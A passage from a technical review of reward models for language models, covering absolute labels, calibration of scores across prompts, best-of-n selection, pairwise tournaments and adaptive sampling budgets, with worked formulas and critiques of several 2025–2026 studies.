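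The loss treats each label $y$ as the answers to three yes-or-no questions, namely whether it exceeds 1, 2 and 3:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P_k+\mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log(1-P_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the predicted probability that $y>k$. Each term is an ordinary log loss, so its expected value is lowest when $P_k$ equals the true probability. The reward is $1+P_1+P_2+P_3$, which then equals the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.7. The scores are therefore scale calibrated with respect to these reactions if training reaches the minimum. Unlike squared-error regression, the method doesn't require the steps between categories to be equal while it learns the probabilities, though adding them up does count each step equally.

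The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on RewardBench, compared with 93.1% for a model of the same size trained on preferences. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the less attractive style, it scored 69.7%, while the best of the eight comparison models scored 62.8%.

Peng and colleagues also measured pairwise calibration on RM-Bench. They used half the pairs to fit a logistic function that turns score differences into probabilities, and tested it on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM, another reward model. ArmoRM also learned from absolute labels, so this result does not show that absolute labels calibrate better than preferences. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ArmoRM's developers first trained it by regression on ratings,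 and used the Bradley-Terry loss only for a final layer that weights the attributes. The calibration errors also don't measure prompt offsets.

In a second test, Peng and colleagues did compare scores across prompts, by computing ROC-AUC over a whole set of 948 held-out conversations. Each conversation had one response and a label for whether the user reacted positively or negatively. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on preferences.

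But the test labels came from almost the same process as WildReward's training labels. In both cases, the same language model classified reactions from the same kind of users. For the test, two of the researchers then checked about 1,000 examples and removed those where a negative reaction seemed to reflect personal taste. WildReward had thus learned to predict nearly the same thing the test measured, while the other models had learned to predict which of two responses people prefer.

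This matters because the prompt alone may predict how users react. Suppose half the conversations are about code and get positive reactions 30% of the time, while the rest are casual and get them 70% of the time. A model that scores every casual conversation above every coding conversation would have a ROC-AUC of 0.70 without reading any responses. Its scores would be useful if the answers about code really are worse, but if programmers simply complain more, a filter based on them would discard good code. A baseline that reads only the prompt would show how much the prompt contributes to the predictions, and ratings by people outside the conversations would help show whether the answers about code are actually worse.

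Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to pick the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, then trained a language model on these preference pairs. The language model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM was used instead. This shows that user reactions can teach a reward model to rank responses, but adding the same amount to all eight scores for a prompt wouldn't change which pair is chosen.

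### Letting annotators reject every response

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could also mark a pair "Neither response is valid". One example in their instructions is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. Both answers are wrong, so asking which is better makes little sense. Wang and colleagues excluded these judgements, although they are among the few that give absolute information about a pair.

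Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make rejection part of the training data. They assume that response $y_i$ is worth $\tilde r(x,y_i)$ to an annotator, and that rejecting everything is worth $C(x)$. Each option also gets an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. With $r(x,y_i)=\tilde r(x,y_i)-C(x)$, the probability of choosing response $i$ from $J$ responses is

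$$P_i=\frac{e^{\tilde r(x,y_i)}}{e^{C(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^J e^{\tilde r(x,y_j)}}=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^J e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

and the probability of rejecting them all is $P_0=1/\big(1+\sum_j e^{r(x,y_j)}\big)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$r(x,y_i)=\log\frac{P_i}{P_0}.$$

A positive score means that annotators would choose the response over rejecting it more than half the time. Adding a constant to every score would change how often the model predicts rejection, so the zero point is fixed. If two responses score 1 and 0, the model predicts that annotators will choose the first 58% of the time, choose the second 21% of the time and reject both 21% of the time. If the scores fall to −1 and −2, these predictions become 24%, 9% and 67%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time in both cases.

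The denominator is the same as in the calibrated softmax, because the rejection option is a virtual candidate with a score of zero. In search, the virtual document has the same label for every query and carries no information of its own, so the level of the scores comes from the clicks. With the rejection option, the level comes from how often annotators reject every candidate, so the anchor works only if they have that option and the developer keeps their answers.

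The zero can still mean different things for different prompts. Rho and Lee treat $C(x)$ as the standard that annotators apply to a particular prompt, which may be strict for a factual question and lenient for a poem. A score of 1 means the response is one point above the standard for its prompt. Such scores are suitable for deciding whether to answer, but not for choosing the best responses from a pool judged by a single standard.

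The model also assumes that each candidate's error is independent. A single response with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of rejection. Ten copies of it would have only a 9% chance of all being rejected, even though an annotator who dislikes the response would reject every copy. Developers should therefore be careful about combining data from tasks with different numbers of candidates.

### Sampling until a response is good enough

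Rho and Lee use the zero to decide when to stop sampling. Their method generates responses in small batches and returns the best one so far once its score exceeds a cut-off. If no response does, the system can decline to answer.

A cut-off of zero becomes less safe as the number of samples grows, because the highest score among many poor responses may be high only by mistake. To correct for this, Rho and Lee collect scores on prompts where few responses are acceptable. If $F(t)$ is the share of these scores at or below $t$, the cut-off $\tau_N$ for $N$ responses satisfies

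$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0).$$

If 95% of single responses to such prompts scored below zero, the best of 16 would exceed zero 56% of the time. The corrected cut-off brings this back to 5%.

They tested the method on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to define acceptable responses and simulate the annotators. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 with two batches of 16.

| | Best-of-32, cut-off 0 | Two batches, raised cut-off | Two batches, cut-off 0 |
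|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable responses turned away | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of accepted responses that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |

The raised cut-off accepted 70% fewer unacceptable responses, but it also rejected about a third of the acceptable ones, compared with 5% for best-of-32. Most of the improvement probably comes from the raised cut-off, not the batches, since the two methods with a cut-off of zero made similar numbers of errors. A fairer comparison would apply the raised cut-off to best-of-32 as well. With a cut-off of zero, the batches reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

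The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a zero from rejections. However, the simulated annotators used the same rejection threshold for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can learn a standard that varies between prompts, which is the main assumption behind $C(x)$.

### Two thresholds for a zero and a unit

One threshold is enough to fix the zero in the Bradley-Terry model because the model assumes a fixed level of noise in people's judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, each response has a mean reward $r$ and its own standard deviation $s$, which is larger when people disagree more about the response. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted preference, so preferences leave the unit undetermined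 as well as the zero.

Fang and colleagues add two labels for each response, saying whether it exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(q_1)=\frac{r-\tau_1}{s},\qquad \Phi^{-1}(q_2)=\frac{r-\tau_2}{s}.$$

Two thresholds give two equations, which determine the mean and standard deviation of a response's score. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also remove the prompt offsets, if the labels mean the same thing for every prompt.

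That condition is hard to guarantee. Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues derive them from the scores of an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge. They set the thresholds at two quantiles of the pooled scores. If the existing reward model gives every coding response two extra points, too many coding responses will pass both thresholds, and the new model will learn the same error. Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets, including in best-of-n selection, but best-of-n can't reveal an inherited error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

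### Keeping scores near zero without labels

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, restrict the scores without using any absolute labels. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for a batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w})+r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2.$$

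The expression in brackets is the average score in the batch. If all the scores drift up by 10 from an average of zero, the penalty rises by $100\lambda$, so training pushes them back down. The penalty addresses the drift that search engineers observed with ranking losses.

The penalty can't tell which prompts have better responses. If half the prompts in a batch gain 5 points and the other half lose 5, the average doesn't change. With random batches, the penalty does discourage such differences slightly. Let $\mu$ be the overall average score and $V$ the variance between prompts of the average score of a pair. The expected penalty is then

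$$\lambda\left(\mu^2+\frac{V}{B}\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on $V$, so a flexible enough model can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every pair an average score of zero. Two excellent responses would then have the same average score as two useless ones, as they do after subtracting each prompt's mean. Real networks may not get close to this, but the penalty pushes their pair averages toward zero whether or not the differences between prompts are errors.

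Hong and colleagues explain the benefit differently, saying that the penalty pulls each extreme score back in proportion to its size. Their formula doesn't do this, because its derivative is the same for every score in the batch. A pair with scores of 50 and −50 adds nothing to the penalty.

In their tests, the penalty nonetheless changed how a reward model ranks responses. On RM-Bench, with $\lambda=0.01$, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, and overall accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 70%. They also used a reward model with $\lambda=0.001$ to train a small language model. Its responses were 39% shorter than with the ordinary reward model, and its win rate on a test that adjusts for length rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, which removes prompt offsets,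 so the language model's results don't show that the scores became more comparable across prompts.

### Clicks, ratings and preferences as labels

Search companies can collect absolute labels with little effort by recording whether each person who sees an advertisement clicks it. Clicks are imperfect evidence of quality, partly because people click more on results near the top of a page. But an advertiser who pays per click is paying for exactly the event that the label records, so a predicted click probability has a clear meaning for every query.

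Conversations with chatbots provide much less feedback. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues found that 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. People who comment may also differ from those who don't. To get more labels, the researchers counted some neutral messages as positive when a similar message nearby was positive. Their instructions also let gpt-oss-120b judge the response when the user's message was unclear, so some labels may reflect the language model's opinion rather than the user's.

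Even a clear reaction may reflect a standard that the developer doesn't want to adopt. For example, users often object when a chatbot refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such objections, about 0.3% of the dataset, and this had a large effect on how their 4-billion-parameter model scored refusals. The correction raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where answering was right.

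Ratings let a developer choose the standard, but people have to apply it consistently. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference rank instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favour the shorter answer if two responses are otherwise tied. Different priorities would produce different labels for the same responses. Agreement between annotators also depends on which labels the researchers keep. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the raw preferences reached 0.49. Removing outlying judgements and undecided pairs raised this to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the filtered helpfulness ratings.

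How raters see the responses may also matter. Ratings vary between prompts in the original HelpSteer, whose annotators worked independently, but hardly at all in HelpSteer2. A reward model trained by regression would therefore learn different offsets from the two datasets, even though both use a scale from 0 to 4.

Asking annotators which response is better avoids some of these problems, because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree. Wang and colleagues cite survey research in which forced choices distinguished people's preferences more finely than ratings did. But comparisons leave out how strict the standard is, which an absolute label has to specify.

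### When answers to two prompts are equally good

More careful rating doesn't settle what the scale should measure. Suppose prompt A asks for the time in Singapore and prompt B asks for a difficult proof. A response to A has a 95% chance of being correct, and a response to B has a 40% chance. The current language model is right 95% of the time on A and 10% on B. Users would accept a chance of at least 99% on A and 30% on B. A correct answer saves them one minute on A and an hour on B.

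| Use | Quantity to compare | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing only reliable answers | Chance of being correct | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Answering only when users would accept the risk | Chance minus the users' standard | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Finding examples better than the model's usual output | Chance minus the model's average | 0 | 0.30 |
| Saving users the most time | Expected minutes saved | 0.95 | 24 |

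The answer to A is better for the first use and worse for the other three. None of these uses gives the true definition of quality, and no single score per answer can rank the two answers correctly for all four.

For responses to the same prompt, however, all four quantities give the same order, because each increases with the chance of being correct. The second and third subtract a number that depends on the prompt, and the fourth multiplies by such a number. Best-of-n therefore works without choosing among the four, but setting a threshold or pooling responses to different prompts requires a choice.

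In advertising auctions, the advertiser's bid solves this problem by setting the value of a click, so the ranking model only has to predict how likely the click is. Few uses of reward models have an equivalent of the bid, so the developer has to express the choice in the labels. If the scores will be used to decide when a chatbot should decline to answer, annotators can record whether they would accept any of the responses to each prompt. If the scores will be used to filter training data by reliability, annotators need one standard for all prompts. They should rate single responses from different prompts in mixed order, so that they don't grade each response relative to others for the same prompt.

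## Best-of-n selection with a fixed or variable number of samples

When every prompt gets the same number of samples, best-of-n depends only on the order of each prompt's scores. Calibrating the scale can therefore change the chosen response only if it changes that order or creates or breaks ties. The scale matters when the number of samples varies between prompts.

### What a perfect ranking achieves

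Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model beats a perfectly accurate one at best-of-n. If a reward model ranks every pair of responses to a prompt correctly, the sample with the highest score also has the highest true reward. No method of choosing among $n$ samples can return anything better than the best of them. $\blacksquare$

In reinforcement learning, the gaps between reward scores matter as well as their ranking. Razin and colleagues shrank the gaps between a true reward function's scores without changing any ranking. A language model trained on the compressed scores improved more slowly than with less accurate reward models that spread their scores further apart. Those reward models ranked at most 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly. The compressed function would have been the best possible choice for best-of-n, because it ranks responses exactly as the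 true reward does.

### Agreement across prompts and choices within a prompt

Developers often check a scorer by correlating its scores with reference labels over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four responses to each prompt from versions of the Llama language model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 as a judge, which is a general-purpose language model asked to grade responses.

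The correlation between these scores and the reference labels was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. To measure how useful the scores were for best-of-4, Landesberg computed

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response}-\text{quality of a random choice}},$$

with each quality averaged over prompts. Recovery was only 21.0%. If a random response had an average quality of 0.70 and the best of four averaged 0.80, the judge's choices would average 0.721. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

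The two results fit together once each score is split into the prompt's average and the response's deviation from it. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two others:

$$r=\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the deviations. Landesberg measured $r_{\text{within}}=0.27$, so the second term contributes only 0.06 to the total of 0.47. A judge that could not distinguish between responses to the same prompt could still have reached 0.41. Search researchers avoid this problem by computing NDCG separately for each query before averaging.

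If quality and scores are normally distributed and standardised within each prompt, with correlation $\rho$, then recovery equals $\rho$ for any $n$. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is $\rho s$, so the expected quality of the top-scoring response is $\rho$ times the expected highest score, which is also the expected highest quality. For five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, recovery was close to the correlation within prompts.

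| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg also applied isotonic regression to these judges' scores. This raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points). Adding response length to the calibration map, which can reorder responses, raised recovery by 2.6 points. But it also made the judges slightly worse at ordering pairs, so the gain probably came from breaking ties.

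The 21.0% recovery depends heavily on which responses are compared. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised recovery to 67.2% and the overall correlation to 0.82, because the judge usually recognised the bad response easily. The four main candidates came from different models and instructions, whereas best-of-n usually samples one model repeatedly. Landesberg tested that case on only 24 prompts, where recovery was 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The reference labels came with the dataset, and Landesberg did not check them against new human judgements. On 512 mathematics problems with objectively right and wrong answers, only 30% of the variance in labels was between prompts, but recovery was still only 30%.

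### Ties and direct comparisons

The judge in the main test used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores. The number of levels can't be the whole explanation, because rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in a simulation with a fixed amount of noise lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The real judge gave similar responses the same score much more often than in the simulation. Reward models usually produce continuous scores, so ties are less of a problem for them, but a high overall correlation can mislead in the same way.

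Asking the judge which of two responses is better avoids most ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by comparing the judge's separate scores with its direct choices.

| Method, best-of-2 | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores tied although the labels favoured one response. When the judge directly chose one response, it was right 78.5% of the time, so its choices evidently reflected differences that its scores didn't record. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raises recovery for both methods.

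The advantage disappeared in a smaller best-of-4 test in which judges compared all six pairs for each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, separate scores recovered 26.2% and comparisons recovered 12.3%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. With so few prompts, each of these percentages has a standard error of roughly 8 to 12 points, judging by the interval reported for the main test. Even so, chance can't easily explain why GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% in this test and 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts. The tests probably differed in some other way too, so the smaller one is weak evidence against direct comparison.

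### Tournaments among candidates

With more than two responses, a developer needs a rule for choosing a single winner from pairwise comparisons. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each pair advances until one response remains. In an all-pairs tournament, the developer chooses the response with the most wins.

| Responses | Separate scores | Knockout comparisons | All-pairs comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
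| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 63 | 2,016 |

The judge reads two responses in each comparison, so a knockout tournament takes somewhat more compute than scoring each response once. A tournament is useful only if the judge reads both responses together. If a reward model scores each response separately, the highest-scoring response wins every comparison, and the tournament returns the same response as ordinary best-of-n.

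*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a useful property of all-pairs tournaments. Suppose $G\ge1$ responses are acceptable and $B$ are not, and the judge is right whenever it compares an acceptable response with an unacceptable one. Every acceptable response then has at least $B$ wins. An unacceptable response can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has at most $B-1$. The winner is therefore acceptable, even if the judge compares the acceptable responses inconsistently. $\blacksquare$

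A knockout gives the same guarantee under the same condition, because only an acceptable response can eliminate another acceptable one. It is more fragile when the judge makes mistakes. A response that wins each match with probability 0.9 survives the three rounds of an eight-way knockout only 73% of the time. However, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which decides each match by a majority vote of judges that look at different aspects, reports that losing strong candidates early was rarely a problem. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems rose with each round of a knockout.

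The quality of the judge may matter more than the format. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared both kinds of tournament with a strong grader that scores each proof separately. Both tournaments beat random selection, but the grader outperformed both at every $n$ tested and used much less compute than all-pairs comparison.

### Larger n exposes errors at the top

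Sampling more responses improves the best one available, but it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this with a single curve. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses whose score lies at quantile $u$ of the scores for their prompt. The expected quality of the response that best-of-n returns is

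$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$, the top of the score distribution. With 64 samples, the selected response is in the top 1% of that distribution 47% of the time.

Suppose a reward model ranks the lower 99% of responses perfectly, with quality $Q(u)=u$, but the top 1% have quality 0.2 and exploit a flaw in the model.

| n | 1 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
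|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

This reward model ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, but using it to choose the best of 256 responses gives much worse results than picking one at random. Ordinary tests of pair accuracy barely detect this flaw because few pairs include a response from the top 1%.

Gui and colleagues prove that if $Q$ never falls, neither does $V$, and that $V$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. When the score is the true reward plus an independent error, the result depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors are normally distributed, quality keeps rising with $n$. If very large errors are common enough, a very high score is eventually almost no evidence of quality, and the average quality of the best-of-n choice falls back to that of a random choice. Normally distributed errors can also lower quality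 if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones.

Their experiments suggest that such declines are uncommon at moderate $n$. They sampled 256 answers per problem on two mathematics datasets and scored them with four reward models. None of the eight combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically clear decline when the reward model was given both question and answer. When one of the models was given only the answers, its accuracy on one dataset peaked at four samples and was six percentage points lower at 256. In public data with 32 responses per prompt, failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows standard best-of-n improving and then getting worse as $n$ grows, while a more pessimistic version that discounts uncertain scores keeps improving.

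Gui and colleagues call their diagnostic "tail calibration", but it uses only labels for the top responses and the ranking of scores within each prompt. Neither scale calibration nor pairwise calibration on ordinary pairs can replace it.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, the incorrect side catches up at roughly

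$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, $n^\star$ is about 23 samples. If the second standard deviation is 1.2, it is about 270,000, so a small error in estimating the spread can change $n^\star$ greatly. Changing the zero or unit of the prompt's scores doesn't affect $n^\star$, because both cancel in the fraction.

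Yano and colleagues decide when to stop sampling without using labels. They fit two normal curves to the scores for a prompt and treat the higher-scoring group as the correct answers. If every answer is wrong, the method still labels one group correct. Manmatha and colleagues' curves for search results had a similar weakness, since they fit poorly when few documents were relevant. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also uses the distribution of scores, but to decide whether to trust the highest scores or treat them with caution.

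### When the number of samples varies

Some prompts need only a few samples, while others benefit from many. A developer can use raw scores to decide how many to draw under some rules but not others.

| Rule for the number of samples | Survives a new zero for each prompt? | Survives a new unit for each prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The same number for every prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Stop above a given percentile of the prompt's scores | Yes | Yes |
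| Sample where the expected gain is largest | Yes | No |
| Stop when the expected gain is below the cost of a sample | Yes | No |
| Stop above a fixed score | No | No |

Let $M_n$ be the highest of $n$ scores for a prompt. The expected gain from one more sample is $\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1}]-\mathbb{E}[M_n]$. Replacing every score $r$ with $ar+c$, where $a>0$, changes this to

$$\big(a\,\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1}]+c\big)-\big(a\,\mathbb{E}[M_n]+c\big)=a\big(\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1}]-\mathbb{E}[M_n]\big).$$

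The offset cancels, but the unit multiplies the gain, so a prompt with a larger unit attracts more samples. $\blacksquare$

An error in the unit may do little damage. Suppose responses to two prompts have normally distributed quality with the same spread, but the same difference in quality produces twice the difference in score on the second prompt. A developer with 16 samples should give each prompt eight. Allocating by expected gain in score gives the first six and the second ten, which loses only about 1.4% of the possible improvement in quality, because the gain from each extra sample shrinks quickly.

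When sampling continues until a score reaches a fixed threshold, an error in the zero point of the scores can greatly increase the number of samples needed. If scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, reaching a threshold of 1.5 takes 15 samples on average. An offset that lowers every score for the prompt by one point increases that average to 161, and one that raises every score by one point reduces it to about three.

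### Allocating a budget in two stages

Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) give a simple example in *AdaBoN* of what a developer can gain by varying the number of samples. Each response earns a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is 95% on the first prompt and 5% on the second, and the developer can draw 50 samples in total. Giving each prompt 25 samples yields an expected total reward of 1.72. The expected total rises to 1.87 if the developer takes ten samples from each prompt, then uses the remaining 30 on a prompt that has not yet produced a 1. This is because the second prompt usually gets 40 samples if its first ten produce no 1.

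Their algorithm extends this idea to continuous scores. It first takes the same number of samples from every prompt in a batch and estimates each prompt's score distribution by placing a small normal curve around every observed score. It then uses simulated draws from these distributions to estimate how much extra samples would raise each prompt's highest score. It assigns the remaining budget one sample at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. This greedy method is optimal when the estimated distributions are exact, because each further sample on a prompt has an expected gain no larger than the one before. The language model can generate all the initial samples in parallel, and then all the extra samples in parallel.

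In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts and an average budget of 120 samples per prompt, 90 of which went to the first stage. Raman and colleagues added up the highest score for each of the five prompts under the adaptive method, then compared this total with the total from drawing exactly 120 samples for every prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots, the adaptive method's median win rate ranged from 54% to 62% across twelve pairs of language model and reward model, counting a tie as half a win.

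They also report that the method competes with uniform budgets 20% larger, but the measure behind this claim makes the method look better than it is. It counts how large a uniform budget the method can match, with ties as successes, and gives medians of 148 to 153 samples per prompt. Their formula applies both allocations to the same list of samples, so they tie whenever the extra samples don't produce a new highest score. This happens often enough that a uniform budget of 120 would also score about 148. The win rates are therefore better evidence of an improvement.

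Raman and colleagues chose win rates because reward scores are often meaningful only in comparisons. But each win depends on a sum of scores over five prompts, so a prompt whose scores are on a larger scale counts for more in both the allocation of samples and the evaluation. The results show that the method finds responses with higher scores, which are not necessarily better responses.

### Stopping relative to a percentile

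Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, decide after each sample whether to draw another. They start from Pandora's box, a classic problem in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best one. If every box costs $c$ and has the same known distribution of prizes $v$, the optimal rule is to stop once the best prize reaches the value $\tau$ for which

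$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,0)\big]=c.$$

At that point, the expected gain from another box equals its cost. Adding five points to every score for a prompt would also raise $\tau$ by five, so the rule doesn't depend on where the score scale has its zero. The scale's unit does matter, because the cost is the same for every prompt.

To make rewards more comparable, Kalayci and colleagues measure each response against a benchmark $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of the scores for its prompt. They define the acceptance rate of a response with score $v$ as

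$$\min\{2\sigma(v-\kappa),\,1\}.$$

A response that scores at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1. The rate falls to 0.90 at 0.2 points below the benchmark, 0.54 at one point below and 0.24 at two points below. Since the formula uses only the difference $v-\kappa$, an offset shared by all scores for a prompt cancels. The method still assumes a common unit, because doubling every score would widen a gap of one point to two and lower the rate from 0.54 to 0.24.

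The algorithm has to estimate the distribution while sampling. After a minimum number of responses, it repeats four steps:

1. Exponentiate the scores and fit an exponential curve to those above the median.
2. Calculate lower and upper bounds on the scale of that curve.
3. Use the lower bound to estimate the benchmark and the upper bound to estimate $\tau$, with acceptance rates as the prizes.
4. Stop if the acceptance rate of the best response so far is at least $\tau$, and otherwise sample again.

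A simpler version stops when the estimated acceptance rate reaches a target that the developer sets.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the simpler version used 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed $n$ with the same average rate. At the same average number of samples, the main version found the higher score in more than 54% of comparisons in most settings. Both tests measure success by the reward model's own scores, so they can't detect the errors that a larger $n$ exposes.

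Using only percentiles would remove the dependence on the unit, but also a reason to treat prompts differently. Stopping at the first response above the true 99th percentile takes 100 samples on average for every prompt, whether the responses are nearly identical or vary widely.

A percentile, like a score normalised by prompt, can't show whether the best response is acceptable. If a language model gets a problem wrong in all thousand attempts, ten of them still score in the top 1%, and each of those ten has an acceptance rate of 1. Deciding whether to return any of them requires an absolute standard, such as the option in Rho and Lee's model to reject every response.

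### Setting the budget from a success probability

For problems with right and wrong answers, the probability of success provides such a standard. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. To make this at least $C$, a developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C=0.95$, the formula gives 2 attempts when $p=0.9$, 5 when $p=0.5$ and 29 when $p=0.1$. If the model predicts 0.5 for a problem where the true probability is 0.1, the developer stops after five attempts, which include a correct answer only 41% of the time. The formula therefore needs scores that are scale calibrated across problems.

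*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) calibrates process reward models for this purpose. These models score the steps of a solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will reach the correct answer. To get labels, Ma and colleagues had a language model complete each partial solution several times and recorded the share of correct answers. They used conditional optimal transport to train a network that predicts a distribution of possible success probabilities from the reward model's internal state. Unlike predicting each quantile separately, this method guarantees that a higher quantile never has a lower value.

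The distribution matters because uncertainty about $p$ increases the number of attempts needed. If $p$ is certainly 0.5, five attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its average is still 0.5, but a 95% chance requires 22 attempts. Ma and colleagues therefore average $1-(1-p)^n$ over the predicted distribution and choose the smallest $n$ that reaches the target, up to 64.

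For the main reward model, calibration reduced expected calibration error by an average of 70% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and by 52% on the harder AIME competition problems. The MATH500 figures include problems used for fitting. Errors on AIME remained large. For solutions from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the error fell from 0.77 to 0.42, so a developer still couldn't take the predicted probabilities literally.

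With uncalibrated scores, the average number of attempts and the accuracy hardly changed, whatever target Ma and colleagues set. With calibrated probabilities, the average number of attempts varied much more, and accuracy rose as it increased. But accuracy would normally also rise if every problem got more attempts, and the main comparison doesn't include a baseline that gives every problem the same number of attempts with the same overall average. The comparison therefore shows that calibration makes the target usable, but not how much the developer gains by giving different problems different numbers of attempts.

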